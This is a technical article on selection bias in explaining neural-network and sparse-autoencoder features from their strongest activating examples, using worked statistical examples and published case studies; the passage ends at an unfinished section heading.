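# Selection bias in explaining model features through their maximally activating examples

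## How are features explained by their strongest examples?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a very large set of simple units. Interpretability is the study of what those units respond to and what they do. One of its most common methods is to run many inputs through the network, find the few that produce a unit's highest values, and describe what they have in common. The method is quick, and the descriptions often look obviously right. But because these inputs are an extreme sample, a description can fit them perfectly and still fit the unit's everyday behaviour badly. This is a form of selection bias.

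### Neurons, features and activations

The most basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on a single number. A language model repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word), so a neuron has one value per token, called its activation on that token.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes a network harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

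A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those combinations. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. Write that activity, at one layer and for one token, as a list of numbers x. The SAE first computes a much longer list of values f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Each is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

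x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction in the space of possible activity. Training penalises the SAE for poor reconstruction and for large values of f, and the second penalty pushes most values to exactly zero. Each f is a feature, and its value on an input is also called an activation. Neurons and SAE units both give one number per input, so the same methods can explain both, and "feature" can refer to either.

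These dictionaries of features are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features on average were active (above zero) on a given token. One feature in the largest SAE is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

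Training doesn't name any of these features, so they have to be named afterwards. Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, with manual inspection typically covering about a hundred. Language models name most of the rest.

### From a ranked list to a description

Most later work follows a pattern set by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older, fairly small and much weaker language model.

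Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who built on OpenAI's code, set out the steps. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron they found the five excerpts containing the highest single-token activations. GPT-4 received those five as a list of tokens with the activation printed beside each one, and replied with a short description of what the neuron responds to. (The lecture notes of Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. On either count, fewer than one excerpt in two thousand reached the explainer.)

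The description is based on only five excerpts, so the next step is to test it on others. GPT-4, now acting as a simulator, receives the description and some excerpts that the explainer has not seen, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. According to GPT-4, a description with such a score accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is a narrower claim than accounting for most of the neuron's behaviour overall, and a wrong description can also score well.

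The same steps work for images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe this existing approach in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* before proposing an alternative. An image model divides a picture into patches, so a feature has many activations per picture, which researchers usually average into one number. Ferrando and colleagues rank the pictures by that average, give the top five to a model that handles both images and text, and ask it for the shared concept. They test the resulting descriptions on a separate set of 50,000 pictures. They also have an image generator draw new pictures from each description and check whether the feature's value is higher on those than on random photographs.

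The two versions rank text excerpts by different quantities. OpenAI's rule ranks an excerpt with one very strongly activating token above an excerpt with moderate activation throughout, but the averaging rule may well rank it lower. The meaning of "strongest example" therefore depends on which quantity the researchers used.

A description can also be tested without simulation. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this work, treats the description as a classifier and checks whether it correctly predicts if the feature is active in a given passage. Their example is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" has high recall, because every active input contains the word, but low precision, because the feature is inactive on most other uses of "stop". The narrower description "*stop* after *don't*" has high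 precision but lower recall, because it misses the "won't" cases. Someone whose five strongest excerpts all happened to contain "don't stop" would naturally write the narrower description, since none of those excerpts would show that the feature is also active after "won't".

Bricken and colleagues treat the same two quantities as properties of the feature and call them specificity and sensitivity. A feature has high specificity for a concept if the concept is usually present when the feature is active. It has high sensitivity if the feature is usually active when the concept is present. So the feature's specificity is the description's recall, and the feature's sensitivity is the description's precision. The names are easy to mix up because a statistician who treats the description as the classifier would call its recall "sensitivity". From here on, "specificity" and "sensitivity" describe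 the feature.

### The practice in 2026

Researchers now have far better models to write the descriptions, but they often choose the evidence in the same way. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) call the ten highest-activating sequences "standard" and use ten themselves. They search 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens and prompt for one or two sentences on the pattern common to all the examples. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers rank every image patch in the test set and save the top 50 for each feature they inspect. They base labels such as landing gear or cockpit on those 50 patches.

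Some uses rely more heavily on the top examples. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) presents inspecting a feature's strongest inputs as a way to check that the feature responds to a single condition. That claim covers the whole range of activations, so inspecting only the strongest ones can refute it but can hardly establish it.

Descriptions inferred from top-activating texts have also been used as training data. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to explain SAE features directly, using between 12,000 and 48,000 such descriptions per SAE. A language model had generated the descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. Meng and colleagues filtered out weak descriptions by checking whether the examples shared a coherent pattern and supported the description, but a description that is true only of the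 strongest examples would probably pass this check.

Not all work explains features from their strongest examples alone. According to EleutherAI, Bricken and colleagues showed their explainer 49 examples from different parts of the activation range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for descriptions that hold across a broader set of contexts in which a feature is active.

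### Why researchers look at the top

The first reason is that most features are inactive on most inputs. The smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 1,048,576 features, and fewer than 300 of them are active per token. A feature of average frequency is therefore active on fewer than one token in 3,500. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, so more than nine times in ten, an explainer reading them would not see a single token on which the feature is active.

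Neurons are less sparse than this, but Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-2's neurons also tend to activate rarely, so a random sample of text gives a poor picture of their activations. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues found that highly activating examples led to better explanations than random ones.

Sparsity is a good reason to discard inputs on which the feature is inactive, but a much weaker reason to keep only the strongest examples. A random sample of the inputs on which the feature is active would also exclude the inactive ones, and sparsity gives no reason to prefer the top five to that sample. When EleutherAI later compared the two, the broader sample did better.

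There were also practical reasons to use the top examples. A program can find the top five in one pass through the data by keeping only the best five so far, whereas sampling evenly across the whole range requires some record of that range. Prompt space was also limited. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's original prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, including its worked examples, while most of the models they used had context windows of only about 4,096 tokens. They concluded that the prompt could not grow much longer. With room for only a few excerpts, choosing the clearest ones must have seemed sensible.

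Bricken and colleagues argue that interpreting large activations correctly matters most, because they have larger effects on what the model predicts. They can make a strong case for this in the one-layer model they studied, but they say the argument rests on heuristics for deeper models.

Selection bias can disappear for a rare feature in a small dataset. Among the features that van der Ben and colleagues examined in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, 258 had at least one activating sequence in their main dataset, but only 143 had at least ten. For the other 115, the "top ten" included every active sequence in the data, so the ranking excluded nothing. Selection starts to matter when a feature has many more active inputs than the list has places, as is normal for a common feature or a large dataset.

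### What "typical" could mean

Whether the top examples misrepresent a feature's typical behaviour depends on how typical behaviour is defined. There are at least three reasonable definitions, and the same description can be judged very differently under each.

Let c(x) be 1 if an active input x fits the description and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(x) be the weight given to that input. The share of the feature's activity that the description covers is

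Σ w(x)c(x) / Σ w(x),

with both sums running over all active inputs. Everything depends on the choice of w.

Setting w(x) to 1 counts every active input equally. The result is the share of active inputs that fit the description, which is both the description's recall and the feature's specificity for the described concept. This weighting suits anyone who wants to use the feature as an alarm, because even a weak activation on irrelevant text causes a false alarm unless the user sets a higher threshold. Bricken and colleagues calculate a share of this kind for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

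If w(x) is the activation itself, an activation of 10 counts ten times as much as an activation of 1. Bricken and colleagues also plot this version and find that most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. This weighting is useful for measuring what the feature contributes when the SAE reconstructs the model's activity, because each contribution is proportional to the activation.

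The last option is to weight each input by how much the feature changes the model's output there. One can measure this by setting the feature to zero and recording how far the predictions move. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar score from Bills and colleagues, who replaced a neuron's real activations with simulated ones and measured the shift in GPT-2's predictions, relative to the shift from fixing the neuron at its average value. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The test took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation between real and simulated activations instead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) similarly distinguishes an observational test, which checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that fit the description, from an intervention test,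 which checks whether the neuron has the causal role that the description implies.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 10 on 100 of them, and all 100 fit the description. Its activation is 1 on the other 900, and 300 of those fit.

- Counted equally, the description covers 400 of 1,000 tokens, or 40%.
- Weighted by activation, it covers 1,300 of 1,900 units, or 68%.
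- If activations of 1 are too weak to change the output at all, it covers 100% of the feature's effect.

A reader of the top five examples would see five that fit and could not tell which of these situations applied. Weighting examples by activation would not justify the top-five method either, because the weak tokens supply 900 of the 1,900 units and would still be drawn almost half the time.

A feature's effect on the model's output can also reveal something that its inputs won't, however they are sampled or weighted. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. It had a much clearer effect on the output, making words such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely. A good description of that feature has to mention this effect.

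Unless stated otherwise, a "typical activation" means one drawn at random from all the inputs that activate the feature, with each input equally likely. This is the strictest standard for judging the top examples when weaker activations fit the description less well. A researcher who cares only about the feature's effects on the output may reasonably reject it.

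## Why do the strongest examples differ from typical ones?

Suppose a feature is active on N inputs in the searched data, and a researcher reads the k inputs with the highest activations. The researcher then sees only the top k/N of the feature's active inputs. If the feature is active on 10,000 inputs and the researcher reads 20, those 20 are the strongest 0.2%.

The list usually stays the same length as more data is searched, so k/N shrinks. If a feature is active on one token in 3,500, the 3.84 million tokens that OpenAI searched when explaining GPT-2 XL would contain about 1,100 active tokens, and the five highest would be the top 0.5% of them. A billion tokens would contain about 286,000 active tokens, and the five highest would be the top 0.002%. Searching more data therefore makes the examples less representative, although more data normally makes a sample more representative.

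If F(x) is the share of a distribution at or below x, the largest of n independent draws is at or below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Smith and Weissman's textbook *Extreme Values* starts from this simple formula. If 99.9% of a feature's activations fall below some value, the highest activation among 100 active inputs has a 90% chance of falling below it too. That chance drops to 37% with 1,000 active inputs and to about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000.

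Selection bias arises when the content of the inputs changes with the strength of the activation. If strong and weak activations came from the same kinds of input in the same proportions, the top 20 examples would be as good as 20 chosen at random.

### Two concepts in one feature

A hypothetical feature shows how large the effect can be. The feature responds to concept A on 5% of its active inputs and to concept B on the other 95%. Its activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 3 for A and mean 1 for B. In an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of values above t is e^(−t/m), so larger values are increasingly rare.

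The share of active inputs with activations above t is 0.05e^(−t/3) + 0.95e^(−t). The share of those inputs that are A is

0.05e^(−t/3) / (0.05e^(−t/3) + 0.95e^(−t)).

Dividing the A term by the B term shows that the odds of A against B above a threshold t are e^(2t/3)/19. The odds are 1 to 19 at t = 0, double every time the threshold rises by about 1.04, and are even when it reaches about 4.4.

The top 20 of 10,000 inputs begin where the share above t is 20/10,000, or 0.002, which puts t at about 9.7. At that threshold, the A term is 0.00194 and the B term is 0.00006, so about 97% of the inputs above it are A. If each of the 20 has a 97% chance of being A, all 20 are A about 54% of the time. In those cases, the reader sees no example of B, the concept behind 95% of the feature's activity by count.

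The same calculation for other amounts of data gives:

| Active inputs in the data | Top 20 as a share of them | Activation where the top 20 begin | Share of the top 20 that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1.7 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4.6 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 9.7 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 16.6 | 99.97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 23.5 | over 99.999% |

Someone with 100 active inputs would see about three examples of A and seventeen of B, and would probably describe the feature as a B feature with some exceptions. Someone with a million active inputs would call the same feature an A feature and have no reason to doubt it. Each description would correctly fit the examples that person saw.

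The description "A" covers only 5% of active inputs. Weighted by activation, A contributes 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per active input and B contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so A's share is 0.15/1.10, or about 14%. (This matches the 14% in the table's first row only by coincidence.) "A" could be a good summary only under a weighting that discounts weak activations much more heavily.

The top 20 also represent A itself poorly. About 500 of the 10,000 active inputs are examples of A, and half of those have activations below 2.1. Only the strongest 4%, about 19 examples, reach the top 20. If those are a special kind of A, the description will be even narrower, as with the reader who sees only "don't stop" and misses "won't stop".

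### How much depends on the invented numbers?

This result depends on the two concepts activating the feature with different strengths, and on which one is stronger. If activations on both had the same distribution, A would make up 5% of the inputs above every threshold, and a top-20 list would contain one A on average. If B had mean 3 and A had mean 1, the top examples would be almost all B, and the description would miss only 5% of active inputs. Selecting the top examples hides whatever activates the feature weakly, so the description misses the most inputs when most activations are weak.

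The exponential shape matters less. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a neuron's activations on a single concept are roughly normal (bell-shaped), and that for most neurons that respond to several concepts, the distributions have distinct means and limited overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial data for testing SAEs, also draws each feature's strength from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. Suppose A has mean 5 and B has mean 3, both with standard deviation 1, and A still accounts for 5% of active inputs and B for 95%. A then makes up about 21% of the top 20 with 100 active inputs, 96% with 10,000 and 99.8% with a million. With normal distributions, a concept with a lower mean but a larger standard deviation will dominate the top examples if the search is big enough.

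Image researchers have known about the problem for years. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that the nine images that activate a unit most strongly, a common set to examine at the time, may reflect only one of several things the unit responds to. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) report a case with numbers close to those in the invented example in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran 721,536 photographs through AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and recorded the activations of several thousand units. For one unit, 59 of the 60 strongest images were Monarch butterflies. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same object, so this one would easily have qualified.

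But the unit was active on more than 120,000 images. The data contained only 1,241 Monarchs, and the unit was inactive on 72 of those. Monarchs therefore made up 98% of the top 60 images but less than 1% of all the images that activated the unit.

This is a real example of the gap, but the 1% figure probably exaggerates it. Gale and colleagues sorted images by the category of the main object, and they suggest the unit responds to an unknown visual feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. If that feature is a wing-like pattern that also occurs on fabrics and flowers, a description of the pattern would fit many more of the active images than "Monarch butterfly" does. Someone looking only at the top 60 images still could not have found this out.

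### Signal plus interference

The two-concept example assumes each input contains either A or B. A similar bias can arise when a feature has one main concept, because other things in an input can also contribute to the feature's activation.

An SAE feature starts as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Suppose that this activity, x, is itself a sum of concept directions, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each a is the strength with which a concept is present. If w is the list of weights for feature i, then, leaving out the constant,

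w·x = aᵢ(w·dᵢ) + the sum of aⱼ(w·dⱼ) over all other concepts j.

The first term is the signal, the contribution of the feature's own concept, and the rest is interference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) uses the same product, w·dⱼ, to describe cross-talk between SAE features, and notes that concept j can affect feature i more than concept i affects feature j. Interference would vanish if w were at right angles to every other concept's direction, but this can't hold for every feature at once when there are more concepts than dimensions.

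Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that superposition should produce some unrelated responses at low activations by default. This is reassuring about the top examples because it implies that interference is mostly a problem at lower activations, but whether that is right depends on how often interference gets large.

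Start with the case where signal and interference are independent and normal, and both average zero. For an activation f, the expected signal is

f × (variance of signal) / (variance of signal + variance of interference).

This is a fixed fraction of the activation. If the signal has standard deviation 2 and the interference has standard deviation 1, the fraction is 4/5. An activation of 10 is then, on average, 8 of signal and 2 of interference, while an activation of 1 is 0.8 and 0.2. (Setting negative sums to zero doesn't affect this, because the formula only concerns inputs with a given positive activation.)

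In this case the top examples contain proportionally as much interference as the weak ones, and more in absolute terms, but they are still better evidence that the concept is present. The signal varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 0.9 at every activation, so the true signal has nearly a one-in-five chance of being zero or less at an activation of 1, and practically no chance at 10. This is a reason to use strong examples to identify one concept, but not to describe the whole range.

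When the signal and the interference have unequal tails, interference's share of the activation changes as the activation grows. A distribution's tail is the part containing its rare, large values, and it is heavier when those values are less rare. The reassuring case is when the signal has the heavier tail. Suppose the signal is exponential with mean 3 and the interference is exponential with mean 1. Interference then supplies about 44% of an activation of 1 on average, but only about 15% of an activation of 10, because its expected size levels off at 1.5 and the signal supplies the rest.

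If we swap the two means, the signal contributes only 1.5 on average at an activation of 10, and the interference contributes 8.5. The feature's own concept then accounts for the smallest share of the activation in the strongest examples.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They studied AI training, where a reward is the sum of true quality and an error, but their theorems hold for any sum of two independent quantities that meet the conditions. Here, those quantities are signal and interference. If interference has a tail heavier than any exponential and the signal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected signal among inputs above a threshold approaches its overall average as the threshold rises. The strongest examples would then contain no more of the concept, on average, than inputs chosen at random. If interference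 instead has a tail lighter than any exponential and the signal has no upper limit, the expected signal grows without limit as the threshold rises.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about selecting by an imperfect measure. As selection gets more extreme, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens only slowly if the gap between them is normally distributed, but it can become negative if the gap follows a power law.

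A feature's top examples can be coherent and still misrepresent its weaker activations. Kwa and colleagues point out that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, usually one of them is extreme, rather than both being fairly large. A single unrelated concept, when strongly present, could therefore account for most of a feature's top activations, and the examples would look consistent because they all contained it. It seems fair to count that concept as part of what the feature responds to, but the weaker activations would still be about something else.

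The theorems assume that signal and interference are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say that the corresponding assumption about rewards seems to fail in practice. Independence is doubtful for text too, because related concepts tend to occur together. A passage about landing gear usually mentions aircraft, so a landing-gear feature may get its signal and its interference from the same passages. The calculations show that either signal or interference can dominate the strongest activations, but not which one does in a particular feature.

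### What a fitted tail leaves out

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists and insurers use it to estimate the risk of floods and huge claims. According to *Extreme Value Distributions* (Kotz and Nadarajah, 2000), the behaviour of extremes, and of values above a high threshold, depends on the tails of the underlying distribution. Statisticians can therefore use the extremes to estimate the tail.

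Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, presented a method for doing this that applies to all common continuous distributions. The modern form, as Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give it, concerns the amount by which a value Y exceeds a high threshold u. Among the values above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

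(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale, σ, measures the typical size of the excess and depends on the threshold. The shape, ξ, determines how heavy the tail is. The tail follows a power law when ξ is positive, which makes very large values possible, and has an upper limit when ξ is negative. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution.

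The approximation is useful to a hydrologist because it doesn't require knowing the rest of the distribution. For the same reason, it can't describe a feature's typical behaviour. Distributions that differ completely in the middle can have the same tail, so a good fit to the tail doesn't show what the middle looks like.

For example, nearly every input to the two-concept feature with an activation above 9.7 is A, so the excess over 9.7 is close to exponential with mean 3, and a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0 and σ = 3 fits it very well. Extending that curve down to an activation of zero implies about 514 active inputs, but there are 10,000. The estimate almost exactly matches the number of A inputs and leaves out nearly all of the B inputs.

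The fit would be just as good if the other 9,500 inputs were examples of a hundred unrelated concepts, or if they were all weak examples of A. In the second case, the description "A" would be perfect. The tail and the top 20 would look the same in each case.

A flood study that Smith and Weissman discuss has the same limitation. The British meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson took the highest flood level in each of 92 years at Hartford, Connecticut, and fitted a related distribution for yearly maxima. He estimated that no flood there could exceed 33.2 feet. The 92 maxima may be a sensible basis for that estimate, but they contain almost no information about the river on an ordinary day, except that it was lower than the year's maximum.

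People who study extremes deliberately leave out ordinary values. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold above which a value counts as extreme, all of which have to balance keeping enough values against letting in ones that aren't extreme. The estimates converge on the right answer only if the share of the data above the threshold shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) explains that the extra data from a lower threshold can distort the fit because they also carry information about the distribution away from the tail, which is the information needed to describe a feature's typical activations.

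Lists of top examples are often too short to describe even the tail of the distribution. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 values above the threshold, whatever the sample size, but many explainers are given only five or ten. The values should also be independent. In Smith and Weissman's example of the best running times in each year, the data include only one time per athlete. Neighbouring tokens in a document are rarely independent, so without a similar rule, one unusual document could take several places on the list.

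*Estimation of tail risk measures in finance* (2024) describes mixture models that fit the tail and the rest of the distribution together, unlike standard generalized Pareto fitting, which ignores everything below the threshold. But a mixture model needs the values below the threshold as data and can't reconstruct them from the values above it.

A researcher who has recorded all of a feature's activations can run one check without reading any examples, which is to compute how far the activations above each threshold exceed it on average. Belzile and Davison explain that this average should change linearly with the threshold if the generalized Pareto distribution fits. For a single exponential distribution, the line is flat. For the two-concept feature, the average is 1.1 at a threshold of zero, 2.0 at 4.4 and 2.9 at 9.7, and then levels off near 3. A bend like this is a good reason to read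 some weaker examples, but it doesn't prove that there are two concepts, since activations on one concept need not follow any standard distribution.

### Selection without measurement error

The strongest examples differ from typical ones even when activations are measured without error. An SAE feature's weights are fixed once training ends, so running the same text through the same model and SAE again gives the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. Similarly, the 20 tallest people in a city would be just as tall if measured again, but they are a poor guide to the height of its residents.

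Selection from a tail differs from the winner's curse, the tendency of an estimate selected for being large to exceed the true value. The winner's curse requires noisy estimates, and a second, independent measurement usually reveals it because the selected items score lower. Repeating the search for top examples doesn't reveal the bias from selecting from a tail. For the two-concept feature, another dataset with 10,000 active inputs would give another top 20 that was about 97% A. A researcher might take the agreement between the two lists as confirmation that the feature responds only to A, when both lists had left out B for the same reason.

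Interference resembles measurement noise in that it adds to the activation without coming from the concept of interest. But the input determines it, so running the same input again doesn't average it away, though changing the input might. Suppose someone rewrites a top example, keeping the concept equally strong but replacing the surrounding content with unrelated content. In the normal case above, with a signal fraction of 4/5, an activation of 10 should fall to about 8 on average, because the rewrite keeps the signal and replaces the unusually high interference with an ordinary amount.

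## What do features respond to below their strongest activations?

Several groups have checked descriptions directly by sampling and examining examples that activate features more weakly, in both language and image models. Features were usually less specific to the described concept at these weaker activations than at their highest, but the size of the drop varied a lot.

### Arabic script, from weak activations to strong

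The clearest measurement comes from the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer language model in 2023. A program can easily recognise Arabic script because its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Bricken and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic-script text than in the data overall, then compared the scores at different levels of the feature's activation.

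Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active, 98% of those with activations above 5, and 81% of all active tokens. The share of active tokens below 5 is therefore not negligible. If only 25% of the tokens below 5 were Arabic, they would have to be about 23% of all active tokens to bring the average down from 98% to 81%. If specificity rises gradually with activation, more than 25% of the tokens below 5 are Arabic, and their share of active tokens must be higher still.

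This is a fairly mild case of the bias. Someone who read only the top examples would label the feature "Arabic script", which fits four in five of the tokens that activate it. Even the weakest activations are good evidence of Arabic. Only 25% of them are on Arabic text, but that is about 190 times its 0.13% share of the training data.

Bricken and colleagues did similar tests on features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. The Hebrew feature was also specific to Hebrew at high activations and weakly active on other text, especially other languages. All ten randomly chosen examples that activated the DNA feature above 6 were DNA. But Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features because the concepts were easy to test for.

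They also looked for Arabic in the top 20 examples for each of the model's 512 neurons and found only one Arabic text. They would have missed from these examples alone that the neuron that best tracked the Arabic feature did respond to Arabic, as a small part of a mixture of non-English languages.

Some features seem to stay just as specific at lower activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents an SAE feature that, at every level of activation, is active only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. By contrast, the single dimension of the model's own activations that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different levels. Other SAE features in the same work are active only on full stops, the word "the" or line breaks. These are about the simplest concepts a feature could represent, and the researchers searched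 for features that matched them.

### Rating the range in bands

Bricken and colleagues used a human rater for concepts that a program can't recognise. They thought their own earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples, and they wanted to correct that. They explain that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing until someone reads their weaker activations.

The researchers divided the range from zero to each feature's highest activation into 11 bands of equal width and sampled examples from the bands. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored bands without knowing whether they came from an SAE feature or a neuron. The score reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how well the examples fitted it, how specific it was and whether the feature's effects on the output made sense. He rated 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, an average of about 2.5 each.

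The median score was 12 for SAE feature bands and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. Higher bands fitted the overall explanation better than lower ones, so the pattern found for Arabic script extended to features that no simple program could test.

Bands of equal width include weak activations that a top-20 list would omit, but they don't show how common those activations are. The two-concept feature from the previous section illustrates this if it has 10,000 active inputs, of which 5% are A and 95% are B. Its highest activation would typically be about 20, so each of the 11 bands would be about 1.8 wide. The lowest band would hold about 82% of the active inputs, nearly all of them B, but A would make up most of the inputs in each of the top seven bands. A rater who gave every band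 equal weight could correctly conclude that "A" was a good description of most of the range, even though 95% of the active inputs are B.

Studies also disagree somewhat about how concepts are arranged within a neuron's activation range. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) cites earlier findings that a neuron's bands contain more uniform content as activation rises, but that its concepts overlap across bands. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found limited overlap for most neurons. Replacing a single description with one for each band could work well if each concept keeps to its own range, but if concepts overlap, the weaker bands will be mixtures however finely one divides them.

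*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also reports that suppressing an SAE feature only within the activation range associated with one concept removed that concept about as effectively as suppressing the whole feature. The narrower suppression did less damage to related concepts and to the model's fluency. The paper concludes that SAE features are "not strictly monosemantic", meaning that some still combine related concepts.

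### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested features for more abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. A text can be about the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, so they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, judge whether each description fitted. For each of four features, Opus rated about 1,000 activations drawn from the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues gave it this scale:

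- 3: the description cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature.
- 2: it is loosely related to that text, or related to something near it.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to something further away in the passage.
- 0: it is completely irrelevant to the whole passage.

Opus rated the strongest activations of all four features as highly consistent with their descriptions, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. At its strongest, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded almost exclusively to references to the bridge. Its weaker activations also included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. A feature for transit infrastructure responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

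*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from the following weeks, drew a much less favourable conclusion from the same ratings. It argues that the median text on which the feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure. It compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid", arguing that the name fits only at very high activations, which are under 10% of the total.

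The 10% figure is rough because the post's author estimated it by eye from Anthropic's graph. If it is about right, this feature is close to the invented two-concept feature and is a far more severe case than the Arabic feature.

The two accounts are compatible, but they give very different impressions. A passage about another San Francisco landmark should score at least 1, since it is vaguely related to the bridge. So if the median rating is 0, most of the feature's activations are on passages with no visible connection to the bridge. A reader could easily assume otherwise, because the weak activations that Templeton and colleagues mention are on San Francisco landmarks and other bridges.

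The post also objects to Anthropic's practice of showing examples from evenly spaced bands, for much the same reason that the calculation above shows. It suggests printing the share of activations in each band next to the examples, which would take almost no work and would have settled the argument about the 10%.

One commenter on the post agreed that a feature shouldn't be interpreted by its highest activation, but argued that activation size matters and that weighting by it would give a fairer figure. The commenter also gave a reason not to dismiss weaker activations. If a feature turns out to combine the bridge with positive sentiment, someone who has read only the strong bridge examples understands it when the bridge is prominent, but not when both parts are weak. A later section covers how much weak activations affect the model's output.

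### A partial repeat in 2026

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated part of the Claude 3 Sonnet test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model also from 2024, using publicly available SAEs. They chose a feature whose automatic description was "mentions of coffee and related terms" and wrote sentences to match each of the four ratings, from 0 (for example, a sentence about quantum fluctuations) to 3 (one about sipping a cappuccino in a coffeehouse). The highest and average activations both rose with each step up in rating.

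This result agrees with Anthropic's, but Templeton and colleagues started from activations and asked how often the concept was present, whereas Ronge and colleagues started from the concept and measured how strongly the feature activated. A feature can do perfectly on the second test and badly on the first, because unrelated text is much more common. Suppose that 1% of sentences are about coffee and all of them activate the feature strongly, while 5% of the other sentences activate it weakly. Activation then rises with relatedness to coffee, yet about 83% of the sentences that activate the feature aren't about coffee. Finding out whether this happens with their feature would require testing it on a large body of text, which Ronge and colleagues say they couldn't do.

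A feature described as "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". Suppressing that feature made the model stop writing about a coffin at a funeral and use words such as "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on "exposure" in photography.

These descriptions are clearly too narrow, but weak activations may not be the cause. "Coffin" may be missing from the description because people write about coffee far more often. Ronge and colleagues also consider other causes, including a feature that combines several concepts and a mistake by the model that wrote the description.

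### Why would weak activations be off topic?

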